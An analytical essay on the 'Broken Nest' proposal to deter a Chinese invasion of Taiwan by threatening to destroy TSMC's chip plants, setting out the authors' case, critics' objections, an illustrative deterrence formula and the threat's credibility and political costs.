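# The Broken Nest strategy: threatening to destroy TSMC's chip plants to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan

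## What did McKinney and Harris propose, and why?

The Broken Nest strategy is a plan to deter China from invading Taiwan by ensuring that conquering the island would do China more harm than good. McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed and named the strategy in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. Jared McKinney taught strategy at the US Air Force's Air University, and Peter Harris is a political scientist at Colorado State University. The part of their plan that drew the most attention is a threat to respond to an invasion by immediately destroying the plants of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced computer chips.

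### Background

Taiwan has governed itself since 1949, when the losing side in China's civil war withdrew to the island. About 23.5 million people live there under a democratic government. The People's Republic of China has never ruled them, but it claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States takes no position on who holds sovereignty. It had a defence treaty with Taiwan from 1954 to 1979, which it ended when it established relations with Beijing. Since then the Taiwan Relations Act has committed Washington to supply the island with defensive weapons, while presidents have mostly avoided saying whether American forces would fight for it. This policy is called strategic ambiguity. Neither Beijing nor Taipei can be sure whether the Americans would fight, which gives Taiwan a reason not to provoke a war by declaring independence.

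TSMC makes only chips that other companies design. Its fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) produce them for phones, cars, weapons and AI data centres. In 2021 McKinney and Harris wrote that TSMC was also China's most important supplier, and that Samsung of South Korea was the only alternative for the most advanced designs.

In 1959 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of deterring an attack, and strategists still use the distinction. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that he will probably fail, for example by deploying mines, missiles and warships that could stop his troops from landing. Deterrence by punishment means threatening consequences so bad that the attack wouldn't be worth it even if it succeeded. Either way, as Harris wrote in an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, the effect depends on both how severe the threatened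 consequence is and how likely the opponent thinks it is to follow.

### Why the authors gave up on denial

For decades the United States relied on denial. In June 1950 President Truman put the Seventh Fleet between the mainland and Taiwan, and in 1996 President Clinton sent two carrier groups to the area. The second deployment worked at the time, but it also convinced China's leaders that they needed anti-ship missiles, and they spent heavily on them. McKinney and Harris argued that by 2021 these missiles and better radar gave China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), a good chance of holding American forces at a distance. They thought the PLA could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened.

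Their evidence on this point is uneven. A Chinese analyst with connections in the PLA Navy told them that the PLA aimed to complete a successful invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. This is one unnamed person's report of a planning goal, and McKinney and Harris say only that it would matter if it were close to accurate. They cite a magazine's account of a war game for the possibility that the United States would lose. But their argument requires only that leaders in Beijing believe they could complete the invasion before help arrived.

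McKinney and Harris thought that Washington could rebuild its advantage only by winning an open-ended arms race against an opponent who would match each step. In a podcast on their article, *Broken Nest* (2021), McKinney said that time favours China in such a race because the United States is on the other side of the world and China values Taiwan more than the United States does.

Washington could also threaten to widen the war. AirSea Battle, an American operational concept from 2010, included extensive strikes on the Chinese mainland. Threatening such strikes is a military form of deterrence by punishment. McKinney and Harris rejected it because they thought Beijing had good reason to doubt that a president would order them against a nuclear-armed country. If a president did, the result could be a catastrophe for everyone, including Taiwan. Even if the United States won, it would have to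 defend the island permanently. So McKinney and Harris looked for penalties that Beijing would expect to suffer without any American use of force.

### Two costs, and a way to change both

An invasion becomes attractive to China when it seems less harmful than leaving things as they are. McKinney and Harris therefore considered the cost of restraint, or what China believes it loses by not invading, which they thought deterrence theorists had neglected. They argued that this cost had been rising because Taiwan's people identified less and less with the mainland, the Democratic Progressive Party had gained at the expense of the Chinese Nationalist Party, and Beijing's treatment of Hong Kong had made unification even less appealing. Chinese hawks believed the United States had helped bring these changes about. If peaceful unification comes to seem impossible, Beijing gains nothing by waiting,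 and even a destructive war may look like the better choice.

The strategy combines penalties for invading with reassurances meant to make restraint more acceptable to Beijing. Washington would restate plainly that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that the United States has no plans to support independent statehood. It would also stop trying to shift the status quo by small steps, while remaining firmly opposed to any use of force. McKinney and Harris also saw room for a smaller American military presence around Taiwan, but only once the new penalties were in place, since Beijing might see an earlier withdrawal as an opportunity.

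McKinney listed the elements of the punishing half in a later podcast discussion with Eric Chan, a US Air Force strategist who disputed the plan, McKinney, Harris and Chan's *Broken Nest* (2022). There are four:

1. Taiwan spends more on weapons that make the island costlier to invade. The article's examples are truck-mounted Harpoon anti-ship missiles, mobile rocket systems and sea mines for the surf zone.
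2. Taiwan prepares a resistance campaign in advance, so that Beijing expects civil disobedience at the least, and possibly guerrilla warfare that reaches the mainland.
3. Taiwan's semiconductor industry is rubble, or at any rate useless, by the time China controls it.
4. Regional powers such as Japan and Australia threaten massive military build-ups if China uses force.

McKinney and Harris took the fourth element further, suggesting that the United States might signal that an attack on Taiwan would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build their own nuclear weapons. They also wanted the United States to prepare to impose economic sanctions on China and isolate it politically.

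McKinney and Harris valued the first element for the losses it would impose on China. Although it looks like denial, and weapons of this kind might defeat a landing, they expected a defence that was "robust but eventually unsuccessful". In the December 2021 podcast, McKinney suggested that Taiwan double its defence budget, then about 2 percent of GDP.

The name comes from a Chinese proverb: "Beneath a broken nest, how (can) there be any whole eggs?" Taiwan is the nest, and if China breaks it, China also loses what it gains from trading with the island. McKinney and Harris found the attitude they hoped to produce in Beijing in a conversation of October 1975 between Mao Zedong and Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state. Mao expected Taiwan to return to China in a hundred years. He said he would not want it if the Americans sent it back now, "because it's not wantable", being full of counter-revolutionaries.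 The strategy aims to make Taiwan unwantable again. The exchange is some evidence that Chinese leaders will weigh Taiwan against other goals, but it was easy for Mao to be patient about an island he had no means of taking from the US Navy.

### The demolition threat

McKinney and Harris worked out the third element, the demolition threat, in the most detail. If TSMC's fabs stopped, they reasoned, China's high-tech industries would grind to a halt while the country was fighting a huge war, and the damage would last for years after the fighting ended. The Chinese Communist Party bases its claim to rule on growth, order at home and national strength. It has also pledged to "basically realize" socialist modernisation by 2035 and to make China a great modern socialist country by 2049. A leader who took Taiwan but lost the chip supply would put those promises at risk.

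The strategy works only if Beijing is certain that the fabs will be destroyed. McKinney and Harris suggest two ways to create that certainty. An automatic mechanism might trigger the destruction once someone had confirmed an invasion, which would spare Taiwan's leaders from deciding, under bombardment, whether to wreck their own economy. McKinney spoke in the first podcast of a device that would destroy the physical capital in the foundries. Neither he nor the article explains how it would work, who would confirm the invasion, or what would guard against a false alarm. Taiwan's leaders could also declare publicly now that they will never let the industry fall into an adversary's hands. McKinney and Harris cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that leaders suffer politically at home when they back down from public commitments, so an opponent can learn something about their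 resolve when they make one.

Skilled people can rebuild wrecked machinery, so the United States and its allies would announce in advance that they would give refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers, and would plan with Taipei to evacuate them quickly. Taiwan would also publish plans to strike mainland fabs with cruise and ballistic missiles. The targets would include the Shanghai plant of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, China's leading chipmaker. The United States, South Korea and other allies would prepare to cut off chip exports to China, so that Beijing could not replace the chips lost in Taiwan with imports from elsewhere. McKinney and Harris found a precedent in Sweden's threat to destroy its own iron-ore mines during the Second World War.

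The article's main figure for China's dependence on foreign chips is that only 6 percent of the semiconductors China used in 2020 were made domestically. That figure predates American export controls and several more years of Chinese investment. McKinney and Harris later gave 16 percent for the same year, probably because the two figures count different things. In the discussion with Chan, McKinney pointed out that Chinese suppliers met only about 10 percent of the country's demand. He said foreign companies also run fabs in China, but those plants depend on parts and supplies from the companies' home countries. By any of these figures, China imported most of its chips or relied on foreigners to make them. None of the three measures how much came from TSMC, which matters most for a threat to destroy its plants.

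### Keeping the free world in, or keeping China out

The idea of a silicon shield, that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack, was around before 2021. McKinney and colleagues distinguished two versions of it. Harris observed that Taiwan's political and business elites treated the industry as a commitment device "to keep the free world in", because countries that need the fabs have a reason to defend the island. He and McKinney wanted to turn it into a device "to keep China out", by making China expect to lose the chips if it invaded.

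The two uses are hard to combine, because a foreign government that would fight to save the fabs has less reason to fight once Taiwan has destroyed them. The demolition threat could therefore deter Beijing somewhat more but make a rescue somewhat less likely. Harris also said it was a common misperception that he and McKinney had argued China wants Taiwan for its chip industry. He said they had argued only that China had come to depend on that industry and that others could exploit the dependence.

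### What the authors concede

McKinney and Harris did not expect any one of these punishments to deter an invasion, but they wrote that the punishments together "might prove effective". In the first podcast, McKinney said a semiconductor crisis was unlikely to deter China alone, and he complained to Chan that everyone discussed the economic threat as if it were the only one. He and Harris also accepted that China could probably conquer Taiwan if it chose to, that demolition would come at great economic cost, and that a leader in Beijing might one day invade regardless of the consequences. They offered the plan as a way to keep the peace for roughly a decade, without resolving the dispute.

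Finally, McKinney and Harris concede that the plan "hinges on" the United States doing nothing that China's leaders would interpret as an act of war. If those leaders regarded the United States as a belligerent, they might strike American forces first, starting the great-power war that the strategy is meant to avoid. This condition would be hard to meet because Beijing would decide what counted as American participation, and the plan calls for Washington to arm Taiwan, arrange to fly out its engineers and lead a chip embargo while Taiwan fires missiles at Shanghai.

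### What became of the threat

A little over two years later, McKinney and Harris (2024) were more pessimistic in *Deterrence Gap*, a monograph for the War College's Strategic Studies Institute. They judged a Chinese invasion within ten years likely, meaning a probability of 51 to 80 percent, and put their own estimate near the top of that range. In a survey they cite, only 10 percent of specialists agreed that an invasion was likely.

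McKinney and Harris were pessimistic partly because of American policy on chips. In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls that cut China off from the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. Since China was already losing TSMC's best products, they argued, the threat of destroying them would soon stop working as a deterrent: "Soon, nothing will be left to take away." They thought Washington should have kept China dependent for as long as possible, because preventing a war matters more than gaining an edge in technology.

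McKinney and Harris kept the demolition threat, under the label "scorched tech", but changed its purpose. In 2021 it was meant to deprive China of chips it was buying. By 2024 they feared that a China unable to make or buy advanced chips might try to seize the fabs, and that the silicon shield had become a "Silicon Magnet". They still denied that chips explain China's wish for unification, but now thought chips gave China a motive to act on it. They wrote that the best remedy was to show that Taiwan could and would destroy the fabs if China tried to take them, though they acknowledged that Taiwanese officials had indicated they would not do this. The threat also became less important. Along with a planned insurgency and the wrecking of ports and airports, it was now an imperfect short-term measure that might serve until Taiwan had a stronger reserve force and the United States had new bombers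 and submarines in service.

McKinney's next book, *Closing the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (McKinney and Hinck 2025), does not include the demolition threat among its recommendations, though his introduction does not retract it. The book is an edited collection of studies by Air University staff and military officers. In the introduction, McKinney dates the silicon shield to 2000–2022 and lists it among the things that used to deter Beijing. He still counts punishment as one way to deter an invasion, but he recommends drones, anti-ship missiles, mobile air defences, reorganised reserves, sturdier communications and energy supplies, and a civil guard. The book's war-gaming team estimated that the weapons Taiwan would need would cost about $14 billion over five years.

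## Would losing TSMC's chips stop Beijing from invading?

Roger Cliff, a specialist on China's armed forces at the Army War College, discussed Eric Chan's dispute with McKinney and Harris in a March 2022 podcast. He said that McKinney and Harris, in their case for the Broken Nest strategy, treat China as a single rational actor that compares invading with waiting.

### The decision as a formula

A formula makes it easier to see what the demolition threat contributes. Both the formula and the numbers below are illustrations and come from neither side of the debate. Beijing invades if

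**pV − C − qD > −R**

Here p is the chance that the invasion succeeds, V is the value of conquest to Beijing, and C is the cost of the war. D is the further loss if TSMC's fabs are destroyed, q is the chance that they are destroyed, and R is the cost of restraint. Every term is Beijing's own estimate, which may be wrong. McKinney and Harris observed that China's 1962 war with India, 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union and 1979 war with Vietnam were military successes but political failures, and that the failures seem to go unnoticed.

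Suppose p is 0.8, V is 100, C is 60, D is 30 and R is 5. Suppose the fighting alone, with no deliberate demolition, would ruin the fabs with probability q = 0.7. Invading is then worth 80 − 60 − 21 = −1 to Beijing and waiting is worth −5, so it invades. If a demolition threat raises q to 0.95, invading is worth 80 − 60 − 28.5 = −8.5, so Beijing waits.

| Case | Value of invading | Value of waiting | Beijing's choice |
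|---|---|---|---|
| No threat (q = 0.7) | −1 | −5 | Invade |
| Demolition threat (q = 0.95) | −8.5 | −5 | Wait |
| Reassurance, no threat (R = 0, q = 0.7) | −1 | 0 | Wait |
| Demolition threat, higher value of conquest (V = 120, q = 0.95) | 7.5 | −5 | Invade |

The threat adds only 7.5 to Beijing's expected loss from invading (the rise in q times D, or 0.25 × 30), because Beijing already expects to lose most of the 30 in a war. So the threat changes the decision only when invading and waiting are already close in value. If the other numbers stay the same, V has to lie between 95 and about 104. Below that range Beijing waits even without the threat, and above it Beijing invades anyway.

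### Is the loss large enough?

In his written critique, as Cliff summarised it, Chan argued that wrecking the chip industries of Taiwan and China would add little to the economic damage of a war across the strait. In the discussion with McKinney and Harris, he said the Party worried more about food and fuel. He also thought Beijing already counted the loss of chips as part of the damage a war would do, and that this expected damage was one reason it hadn't invaded yet.

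Cliff agreed that the extra cost was minor. He pointed out that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year. A war would probably end that trade, and perhaps much of China's trade with Europe and its access to foreign investment and technology.

Chan and Cliff are probably right about the relative sizes of the costs, but a small extra cost can still change a close decision. In the example, the threat adds 7.5 to expected costs that total 88.5, and this reverses the decision. Nobody outside Beijing knows whether its actual decision is close, which is a problem for McKinney and Harris.

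The food and fuel argument also has a weakness. Chan was describing what China would lose in a long war with the United States, but McKinney and Harris designed their plan to deter Chinese leaders who doubt the Americans would fight. Such leaders would have less reason to fear an oil blockade, though they might still expect a trade embargo.

Neither side estimated D. Harris said he was open to debating its size, but wanted evidence that China could easily bear the loss. He cited a *New York Times* report that, according to US intelligence officials, Xi Jinping worried about access to Taiwanese chips. Even if the officials were right, the report shows only that D is above zero. American export controls have since changed the size of D.

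### Would Xi accept the pain?

Chan also argued that the plan was suited to "a pre-Xi Chinese Communist Party". Xi had cracked down on Hong Kong, technology companies and private education, and imposed strict COVID rules, all at a cost to the economy. Chan expected both Xi and the Chinese public to accept much greater losses for Taiwan. In the formula, Xi would give C and D less weight relative to V.

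McKinney answered that the Party's legitimacy rests on more than unification, and that if China had no chips, suffered heavy casualties and faced sanctions, it would fail at its other goals. Chan thought this worry about legitimacy applied to 2009 or 2010, before Xi took power and dealt with it harshly. He conceded that economic threats still deter Beijing somewhat, though less than ten or twenty years before.

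Chan's examples are good evidence that Xi will give up some growth for political control. They are weaker evidence about a war, because an invasion would be much harder to undo than those policies. Xi could relax them if they did too much harm, as he did in December 2022, when Beijing dropped most of its COVID restrictions after protests and a slowdown. In their 2024 monograph, McKinney and Harris thought it equally possible that Xi would spend his remaining years anxious to avoid a war that could spoil his domestic achievements. They called confident claims about his psychology speculative.

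Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a more direct test of economic threats. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* (2022) points out that repeated warnings of sanctions did not stop Vladimir Putin, but the case doesn't show why they failed. Putin may have been willing to accept the economic damage, or he may have expected a quick victory and weak sanctions. If he misjudged the damage, making the penalty certain in advance might have helped. McKinney and Harris want to make the destruction of the fabs certain in the same way.

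McKinney's other answer was that chips are only one of four levers. The other three would all raise C, and better weapons might also lower p. Chan thought the chip threat, though weak, was probably the strongest of the four. He said China's People's Armed Police had decades of experience suppressing unrest, while Taiwan's people had no experience of waging an insurgency, lived mostly in large cities and could not easily get supplies from abroad. He also thought that if Taiwan fell, South Korea might move closer to China instead of arming against it. Harris agreed that Taiwan wasn't ready for a guerrilla war and that its neighbours weren't yet making credible threats, but said they should prepare. So in 2022, the levers meant to support the demolition threat were mostly not yet in place.

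### Would the war destroy the fabs anyway?

Threatening to destroy the fabs adds little if they would probably not survive an invasion anyway. Chan said that Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters and several fabs, is about seven miles from a possible Chinese landing area, so the fighting would probably hit the plants even if nobody aimed at them. Michael Turton, a *Taipei Times* columnist, argued in The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant* that a war would cut the fabs off from electricity, water, skilled staff and imported materials. He added that the most advanced machines need extensive cleaning after even a few days offline.

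Harris replied that he and McKinney were proposing "guaranteed disablement", not just a chance of incidental damage. The distinction is sound, but how much it matters depends on what Beijing already believes. If Beijing already puts q at 0.9, invading is worth −7 in the example and the threat is unnecessary. If Beijing puts q at 0.3 because it expects to capture the fabs in working order, invading is worth 11, and a threat that raises q to 0.95 lowers that value by 19.5, to −8.5.

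McKinney and Harris argued in 2024 that Beijing could reasonably expect to capture the chip industry intact, since Taiwanese officials had denied any plan to destroy it. Chan and Turton described what would probably happen to the fabs, but deterrence depends on what China's leaders expect. TSMC also has large fabs in Taichung and Tainan, not just those seven miles from a beach. Harris's argument is more persuasive on this point, provided that Beijing believes someone would carry out the threat.

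But the threat could also raise p, Beijing's estimate of its chance of success, because it makes a foreign rescue less likely. If p rose from 0.80 to 0.84, invading would be worth −4.5 with the threat in place, and Beijing would invade anyway. Cliff said that anything that adds to Beijing's losses from an invasion "can only contribute" to deterring it, but that is true only if the other terms stay the same.

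### What is Taiwan worth to Beijing?

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, China's wish to control Taiwan predates semiconductors and would be just as strong if the island were poor and agrarian. The article concludes that the prospect of losing the chip plants is unlikely to deter China, because if it attacks, it will already have accepted the economic costs.

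The history is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. As Harris had told Chan, the plan never depended on China wanting Taiwan for its chips. Even if V has nothing to do with the chip industry, D still counts against invading. A government that starts a war has also, almost by definition, accepted the costs it expects. Deterrence is meant to work earlier, when the government might still find those costs too high. The Council on Foreign Relations article's conclusion would follow only if Beijing valued Taiwan so highly that no plausible economic loss would matter. The table's last row, with V at 120, is a mild version of that case.

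Cliff gave a reason to take that possibility seriously. He said China already had almost every material benefit of unification, because people, goods and investment moved across the strait with few restrictions. The main exception was the ability to station troops on the island, which Beijing had offered to forgo if Taiwan accepted unification voluntarily. The remaining benefits were almost entirely symbolic. A leader who achieved unification could expect to be remembered as a national hero, and no outsider can calculate how much he would sacrifice for that. This is a serious problem for the demolition threat, because in the example it works only if V lies within a range of about nine points, and V is the number that foreign governments are least able to estimate.

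Cliff also doubted that a government can be treated as a unitary rational actor. He cited the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that no single person dictates the result, so the theorem applies less well to a government that one man dominates. More practically, Cliff argued that China's leaders will do whatever keeps them in power, even if it harms the country. D should therefore stand for the danger to the Party and its leader, which might be larger or smaller than the loss to the Chinese economy.

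McKinney and Harris replied in 2021 that if Beijing didn't weigh costs and benefits at all, no form of deterrence would work, including a threat to defeat the invasion. They added that Beijing had tolerated the status quo despite calling Taiwan a core interest. In 2024 they also cited the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel's finding that China has tended to settle territorial disputes by compromise. Taiwan may be an exception, since Beijing attaches more importance to it than to mountain borders.

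Cliff still thought the plan had some merit and should be taken seriously, but he considered it foolish to rely on punishment alone. He preferred denial, and disagreed that China could already conquer Taiwan or that stopping it would require an all-out arms race. In the example, lowering p from 0.8 to 0.75 reduces the value of invading to −6, which deters Beijing without any threat to the fabs. Chan wanted the United States to threaten much greater military losses. Cliff rejected this as hugely escalatory and likely to cause the kind of war McKinney and Harris were trying to avoid.

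### Would reassurance work better?

In the example, reducing R from 5 to 0 has the same effect on Beijing's choice as the demolition threat, without requiring anyone to rig factories with explosives. Chan and Cliff both objected that the United States was already offering the reassurances that McKinney and Harris recommended. Chan also denied that restraint was becoming less attractive to Beijing, noting that polls in Taiwan repeatedly found large majorities for keeping the island's ambiguous status. But people can favour the status quo without ever wanting to join China, and Beijing cares about the prospect of unification.

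Washington also had more room to reassure Beijing than Chan and Cliff allowed. In May 2022, two months after the podcasts, President Biden said in Tokyo that the United States would intervene militarily if China invaded Taiwan, which many took as a departure from strategic ambiguity. In 2024 McKinney and Harris suggested that a president declare that American forces would not be permanently stationed in Taiwan, and that Washington stop answering each Chinese move with a symbolic move of its own. They expected this to make Chinese pressure less frequent but not to end it.

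R matters a great deal because it could become very large. Cliff thought China's leaders would accept almost any harm to avoid losing Taiwan permanently. In a paper on the chip industry, Defense Priorities similarly called the silicon shield a weak deterrent because Beijing may accept enormous economic costs to avoid losing the chance of unification. If R is 10 instead of 5 in the example, Beijing invades despite the demolition threat.

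Time could have the same effect. The formula compares invading now with never invading, but Beijing can also invade later. McKinney and Harris argued in 2024 that new American bombers and submarines would reduce China's chances of success from about 2030. If Beijing agrees, it would give up its best opportunity by waiting. A demolition system that took years to install would give Beijing another reason to attack early.

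### Sweden's iron mines

Sweden's wartime threat to its iron-ore mines is the only historical precedent that McKinney and Harris offer. They describe it in one sentence as part of Sweden's strategy for deterring Nazi Germany, citing a 1960 article by M. Gunnar Hägglöf in *International Affairs*. They don't explain how Sweden communicated the threat, whether German leaders believed it, or whether it affected their plans. Germany never invaded Sweden, but Sweden also sold it large quantities of ore and let German troops cross its territory. Germany may therefore have held back because the threat worked or because it had no need to invade.

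Even if Sweden's threat worked, the comparison with Taiwan is weak. As The National Interest observed in its 2022 critique, Germany needed the ore for its war effort, whereas China's ambition for Taiwan is also ideological and historical. If Germany had invaded for the ore and Sweden had destroyed the mines, Germany would have lost both the supply it had been buying and most of the value of conquest. In the formula, Sweden's threat reduced V as well as adding an expected loss of D. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and a successful invasion would still give it that territory if the fabs were destroyed.

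The precedent better fits the later fear that China might invade partly to seize the fabs. In 2024 McKinney and Harris quoted Chen Wenling, chief economist of a think tank that China's main economic planning agency oversees. She said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Censors removed the remark, perhaps because the government disagreed with it or perhaps only because it was embarrassing. If working fabs would be worth another 20 to a victorious China, the threat contributes 11.5 in the example instead of 7.5, because it also removes most of that value. But that is still a small part of what Beijing would be fighting for.

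## Would anyone carry out the threat, and is demolition needed?

The example in the previous section assumed that Beijing believes the demolition threat, but it may not, because the threat has a commitment problem. Taipei benefits from making the threat, which might prevent a war, but has much less reason to carry it out. Once Chinese troops are landing, deterrence has failed, and blowing up the fabs would not make them withdraw. It would also destroy Taiwan's most valuable industry while the island was still fighting to survive. If Beijing expects Taipei to reason this way, the threat hardly changes q, the chance that the fabs are destroyed.

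McKinney and Harris thought Beijing had to be certain that the plants would be destroyed, but the example doesn't require certainty. Beijing waits if q, the chance of destruction, is above about 0.83, and the fighting alone brings it to 0.7. To reach the threshold, Beijing must see a roughly 45 percent chance that Taipei would destroy whatever the fighting spared. That is still high, given that Taipei has denied having any such plan.

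In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) wrote that the idea for Broken Nest came partly from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*. In the novel, Earth holds off alien invaders by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds to the rest of the universe, which would doom them both. In the next volume, the invaders attack as soon as a gentler person becomes responsible for carrying out the threat, and she doesn't do it.

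Taipei's incentives would also change during a war. Suppose working fabs are worth four times as much to Taiwan if it survives as denying them to China is worth if it loses. Taipei should then wait to destroy them until it thinks its chance of survival is below 20 percent, and by then Chinese troops may already hold the plants. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on keeping the industry out of Chinese hands, describe the same dilemma for sabotage. They add that engineers inside the fabs might disable equipment on their own initiative. So Beijing couldn't count on capturing the plants intact even if Taipei wanted to spare them. Engineers might also refuse an order to destroy the plants.

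### An automatic trigger

McKinney and Harris's first remedy, an automatic mechanism, would take the decision away from leaders who might back down. But someone would still have to define what counts as an invasion. Yadav and Reason cite two military analysts who thought China's best option might be to attack in three stages, first taking Kinmen and other small islands near the mainland, then the Penghu Islands, and only then landing on Taiwan's west coast. Triggering the mechanism at the first stage would sacrifice the chip industry over a few outlying islands, while waiting until the last would give China time to find and disable it.

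A blockade is even harder to plan for. If only a confirmed invasion triggered the mechanism, Beijing could use a blockade to pressure Taiwan without risking the fabs. If a blockade also triggered it, Taiwan would destroy its main export industry in a crisis it might have survived.

False alarms create a similar trade-off. An official with the power to stop the mechanism could keep a mistaken warning or a hacked sensor from destroying the fabs in peacetime, but Beijing could then hope the official would stop it in a real invasion too. It's also unclear who would control the mechanism. TSMC is a private company with mostly foreign shareholders, and the government would need legal powers to rig its plants.

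A trigger that works perfectly would also leave China with no economic reason to call off the rest of the invasion, because the damage would already be done. The National Interest asked whether the strategy could stop an invasion already under way, and early demolition probably could not. Intact fabs would at least give Taipei something to bargain with.

### A public promise

The second remedy, a public promise never to let China have the industry, is believable only if voters would punish a leader for breaking it. But in Taiwan, a president who promised to destroy the plants of the country's best-known company would probably lose votes at the next election, and few voters would complain if a later president dropped the promise.

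The evidence on public opinion is indirect. In a February 2025 poll by the Foundation for the People, reported in the Taipei Times (2025), more than 80 percent of respondents opposed transferring TSMC's advanced technology to the United States. Opposition to sharing technology in peacetime doesn't show how people would view destroying the factories in a war, but it suggests that they feel strongly about keeping the industry. Wen-Chin Wu, a political scientist at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, found in several waves of surveys that the debate over TSMC's investments is now closely tied to how people see national defence, according to APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*.

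In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States, and Taiwan's cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). The statement wasn't about demolition, but a government that tells voters it is protecting the industry would find it awkward to also pledge to destroy it.

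Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, argued on social media that if Taiwan shows no willingness to destroy TSMC, China will take this as weak resolve and become more likely to invade, according to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*. Yadav and Reason instead expect Taiwan to avoid wrecking its own industry because doing so could look weak or desperate. Neither side offers evidence of which conclusion Beijing would draw.

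### Taiwan's demolition or America's?

Public debate has mixed up three ideas. McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to threaten to destroy its own plants, with American support. Some American politicians have talked about the United States destroying them. Others expect someone to disable the plants' machines without demolishing the buildings.

Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, is the best-known source of the American version of the threat. At a Nixon Foundation event in November 2022, he said he didn't think the United States would ever allow China to take the factories intact, according to Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*. In a March 2023 interview in Doha, reported in Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023), he said America and its allies were "never going to let those factories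 fall into Chinese hands". He compared the choice to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, after France surrendered to Germany, which killed more than 1,000 French sailors. O'Brien did not say that a plan existed. Asked whether the plants would really be gone, he answered, "I can't imagine they'd be intact". Hioe writes in *Bad Taiwan Takes* that O'Brien later denied having made the claim.

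The French comparison shows why an American threat might be more believable than a Taiwanese one. Britain was willing to sink the French warships partly because they weren't British, though it had to kill recent allies to do it. But Britain was trying to keep the ships from Germany, not to deter an attack on France, which had already fallen.

Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, was more cautious about the threat than most accounts of his remarks suggest. At a Milken Institute conference on 2 May 2023, he mentioned the threat to "blow up TSMC" as "one of the interesting ideas out there", according to The Washington Times (2023). Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official on the same panel, called it a terrible idea that would cost the world economy $2 trillion within a year. Moulton replied, "I'm not promoting the idea". He had also said that it wasn't necessarily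 the best strategy and that the Taiwanese disliked it, according to FTV News' *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023). A clip without these qualifications went viral on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, under a title calling for bombing TSMC "to contain the mainland". Moulton blamed the Chinese Communist Party for the edit in Focus Taiwan's *Remarks about blowing up TSMC 'selectively clipped'* (2023).

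Taiwanese media dropped the qualifications too. A Taiwan News report on the response of Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defence minister, quoted Moulton as saying that the United States "should" make the threat. On 8 May Chiu said that anyone who wanted to bomb a facility in Taiwan, even for defensive purposes, had exceeded the norms of defence, and that the armed forces would not tolerate it. He was answering a question about American bombs, so he left open whether Taiwan might disable its own plants.

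An American strike would contradict the original plan, which depends on China's leaders not seeing an American act of war. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it would probably count American bombs on Hsinchu as an attack on China. Hioe (2023), an editor of the Taiwanese magazine *New Bloom*, argued that Taiwan would also treat the strike as an act of war and resist it. The United States could then be fighting both China and Taiwan. McKinney wrote in 2024 that he and Harris had never meant the United States to act on its own.

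There is little sign that Washington has adopted the idea. Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war* reported in October 2022 that the Biden administration had considered evacuating TSMC's engineers in hypothetical exercises but had no plans to consider destroying the plants. Colby supported destruction before he took office, writing in a May 2023 post quoted by Data Center Dynamics that it would be "insane" to let China have TSMC "untouched". At his Senate confirmation hearing in March 2025, he pressed Taiwan to raise defence spending towards 10 percent of GDP (Taipei Times, 2025). His earlier posts show the views of one influential official, not government policy.

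### The price of making the threat

The threat can do harm in peacetime even if it never has to be carried out. In December 2021, a month after the article appeared, China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal on its website. Around the same time, Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, began collecting suspicious information from Chinese accounts, eventually recording 2,900 items (Robbins, 2023, *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips*). Many were about TSMC, including the claim that "the United States will blow up TSMC". McKinney complained that such posts almost never mentioned that China would have to invade first.

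In March 2023 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, accused Washington of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. That month, *US 'chip war' puts Taiwan's semiconductor sector in tough position* (2023), an article in the state-run Global Times, cited both O'Brien and the War College paper as examples of American hysteria.

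Hioe thinks the remarks also help Taiwan's pan-Blue camp, the parties grouped around the Chinese Nationalist Party (KMT), to argue that the United States is unreliable. A KMT legislator, Hung Mong-kai, said the idea made it seem a crime to own a precious jade. None of this measures how many people changed their minds. Taiwan's ruling party did badly in the local elections of November 2022, but Robbins notes that the reasons may have been unrelated to TSMC. China would also have attacked American motives without the article, but the article and O'Brien's remarks gave it real quotations to use.

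If Taiwan did carry out the threat, Yadav and Reason expect morale to suffer and Beijing to claim that it had tried to save the industry while "separatists" destroyed it. They also think the United States would have less material reason to launch a counter-offensive. If Washington had advised the demolition, Taipei might conclude that little direct help was coming. Taiwan might not get its industry back even if it won the war, and they point to Japan, which has struggled to recover the position in chips that it lost in the 1990s.

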